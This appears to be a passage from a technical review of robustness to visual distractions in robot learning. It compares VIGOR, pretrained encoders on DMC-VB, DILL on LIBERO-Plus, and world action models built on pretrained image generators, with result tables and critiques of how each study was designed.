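On the two control tasks in the ablations, VIGOR's average across all seven kinds of distraction was 864 at the easy level and 781 at the hard level. It was first or close to first on every kind except video. SimGRL led on hard video with about 0.79 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.05 for plain TD-MPC2. The paper plots VIGOR's video scores but does not give the numbers. SimGRL also trains with overlays, so the choice of augmentation alone doesn't explain its lead. SimGRL's advantage did not extend to other conditions, since it averaged 710 on the control tasks and only 40 on Robosuite.

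The VIGOR paper attributes the method's robustness to its consistency losses rather than to any particular augmentation, because versions with random convolution or frequency masking also generalised well overall. The results for individual distractions support this claim less well. The version with random convolution did well on new colours, which resemble what the filters produce, but its performance dropped sharply on background video. The augmentation still determines which changes in appearance the losses train the network to ignore.

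Camera rotation was harder still, and no method remained reliable at unfamiliar angles. VIGOR had not trained on any rotations. Applying VIGOR's losses to DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, raised the average from 635 to 768 on the control tasks and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite, so the approach is not specific to TD-MPC2. This version outscored the original VIGOR on hard video, but it scored half as much as unmodified DreamerV3 on the cube-lifting task.

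### Does pretraining the encoder help?

Augmentation adds variety to the agent's own images. An encoder can also learn from other data before the agent learns its task. Ortiz and colleagues tested this with DMC-VB, whose datasets each contain a million steps of recorded behaviour. They trained an encoder in one of several ways, froze it, and trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions. The table shows the average return after training on expert recordings, with no distractors or with moving ones, which combined background videos, a moving camera and changing robot colours.

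| Encoder training | Walker | Cheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (encoder and policy learn together) | 948 / 913 | 861 / 329 | 587 / 82 |
| Predicting actions | 947 / 883 | 824 / 250 | 428 / 61 |
| Reconstructing images | 932 / 294 | 543 / 228 | 57 / 13 |
| DINO, pretrained on ordinary photographs | 594 / 33 | 254 / 120 | 36 / 9 |
| Predicting the next vector | 59 / 33 | 155 / 13 | 24 / 2 |
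| No encoder (policy receives the true state) | 960 | 890 | 780 |

No pretrained encoder beat ordinary imitation learning under distractors. On Cheetah with distractors, the best image-based policy earned almost two thirds less return than a policy given the true state could.

This is weaker evidence against pretraining than it looks. All the encoders except DINO trained on the same recordings as the policy, so pretraining added no new images. DINO expects images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Ortiz and colleagues padded their 64-by-64 images to fit, which left 92% of its input blank. The encoders also stayed frozen, so training the policy could not correct their faults. The test distractors were new draws from the same distribution as those in training, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the methods handle unfamiliar kinds of background.

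Pretraining helped when expert data was scarce. Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders on a full dataset of mixed quality and then trained policies on only 20 expert recordings. These policies did better than ones that learned from the 20 recordings alone, especially with distractors. Adding the mixed-quality recordings to the imitation data made the policy worse, because it then copied poor behaviour.

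A maze test is closer to goal-conditioned learning. Encoders pretrained on journeys to many hidden goals improved policies that were then trained on ten demonstrations of reaching one fixed goal. But the goal was never given as an image, so the test does not show whether pretraining makes two images of the same goal look alike to the agent.

### Robot policies that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models follow written instructions, combine large-scale pretraining with varied robot data, and usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Written instructions don't include a background as goal images do, and imitation needs no reward computed from images. These models therefore avoid two of the ways a new table can cause errors in an agent with image goals, although they can still misinterpret the current image.

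They can also learn to ignore the goal. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm. In training, the camera showed one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. The researchers then swapped the views. Their base model never completed the requested task, and 73% of the time it carried out the task that had gone with the view in training. The camera angle revealed the goal during training, as the table did in the earlier example.

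Their remedy, DILL, first trains two video encoders on about 158,000 recorded trajectories with altered appearance. The task encoder learns to give the same clip similar vectors under different alterations, such as a new viewpoint or background. The domain encoder learns to give different clips similar vectors if they share an alteration. A further loss discourages correlation between the two encoders' outputs. The robot policy then learns to predict the task vector of the next few images. It chooses actions from this prediction and a representation of the current image. A similar loss discourages correlation between that representation and the domain vector.

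DILL succeeded in 58% of trials with the views swapped, and its shortcut rate fell to 0.05. A version that predicted ordinary video features, which mixed task and appearance, still had no successes and a shortcut rate of 0.65, so predicting the future was not enough by itself.

#### LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of the simulated manipulation tasks in an earlier benchmark, LIBERO. Kim and colleagues trained every model on the original LIBERO tasks, with no images from LIBERO-Plus, then tested the models on LIBERO-Plus's four kinds of visual change. They compared only models that use a single outside camera and no camera on the robot's wrist. The table gives success rates.

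| Model | Original | Background | Lighting | Camera | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 34.8% | 8.1% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 1.8% | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 93.6% | 76.8% | 10.4% | 49.9% |
| DILL's base model with DILL's augmented data | 82.0% | 50.5% | 56.8% | 39.3% | 6.3% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 68.7% |

DILL averaged 69.1% over the four changes, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, the next best. The base model trained on the same augmented data averaged 38.2%, although it matched DILL on the original tasks. As with VIGOR, the varied images helped much more with an invariance loss than without one.

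On new backgrounds, however, OpenVLA-OFT lost less than 2 points and finished almost 24 points ahead of DILL, without any loss designed to remove the background. OpenVLA lost more than half its successes, and OpenVLA-OFT starts from that model and mainly changes how it learns the new tasks. A good training recipe can therefore matter more for backgrounds than enforced invariance. DILL's advantage comes mostly from shifts in camera angle and noise, and its encoders were trained on altered viewpoints and degraded images.

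Kim and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot, using kinds of visual change that the encoders had not been trained on. With cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, DILL succeeded in 82.0% of trials and the base model in 64.0%. With the kinds of change used in training, the rates were 83.8% and 48.3%. DILL did almost as well on the new kinds of change, but the base model's higher score on them suggests that they were easier.

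### What a pretrained image generator contributes

World action models are robot policies built on networks that generate images or video. These networks are pretrained on large collections of pictures, then trained further to predict the results of actions. *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, October 2026) compared nine of these models, all trained on the original LIBERO tasks, on the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus.

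The clearest comparison is between a policy built on FLUX.2, a pretrained image editor, and one built on the same network without pretraining. Pretraining raised the success rate from 56.8% to 84.9% with new backgrounds and from 71.4% to 98.5% under new lighting. But it doesn't guarantee robustness. A policy built on the pretrained video generator Wan2.2 succeeded in only 53.7% of trials with new backgrounds, less than the FLUX.2 network without pretraining.

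Chun and colleagues looked for a property of the generator, measurable before any robot training, that would predict such differences. They took 40 clean images and found the directions in which the network's vectors vary from one scene to another. They then changed the appearance of each scene and measured how far its vector moved outside those directions. If d is the movement and Pd is the part of it that lies along the clean directions, the score, called nuisance orthogonality, is

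q = 1 − ‖Pd‖²/‖d‖².

Suppose the vector has two numbers and clean scenes differ only in the first. A new background that moves the vector by (3, 4) scores 1 − 9/25 = 0.64, because the change in the first number looks like a change of scene. A movement of (0, 5) scores 1, and later training can discard it without losing information about the scene.

| Generator | Score, background | Success, background | Score, lighting | Success, lighting |
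|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.774 | 84.9% | 0.845 | 98.5% |
| Kiwi-Edit | 0.741 | 68.0% | 0.811 | 94.4% |
| Ovis-U1 | 0.718 | 66.7% | 0.772 | 86.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 0.700 | 69.4% | 0.712 | 82.6% |
| SANA-Video | 0.696 | 62.3% | 0.803 | 94.4% |
| MAGI-1 | 0.662 | 66.4% | 0.683 | 87.4% |
| FLUX.2 without pretraining | 0.584 | 56.8% | 0.778 | 71.4% |
| FlashMotion | 0.515 | 50.9% | 0.682 | 90.9% |
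| Wan2.2 | 0.420 | 53.7% | 0.631 | 78.2% |

Across the nine models, the correlation between score and success is about 0.84 for backgrounds but only 0.48 for lighting. The models differ in architecture and training data, and the success rates for Wan2.2, OmniGen2 and Ovis-U1 come from earlier papers, so the property the score measures may not be what makes a policy robust. Calculating the score also requires altered images, which Chun and colleagues took from LIBERO-Plus. A researcher who chose a generator by this score would be using images like those in the test, which strict domain generalisation does not allow.

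After robot training, all four kinds of visual change moved the vectors in the FLUX.2-based policy less than before, relative to the differences between clean scenes. The reduction was weaker and less consistent in the policy built on Wan2.2. This change during training may help explain why pretraining helped here but not in DMC-VB, where the encoder stayed frozen.
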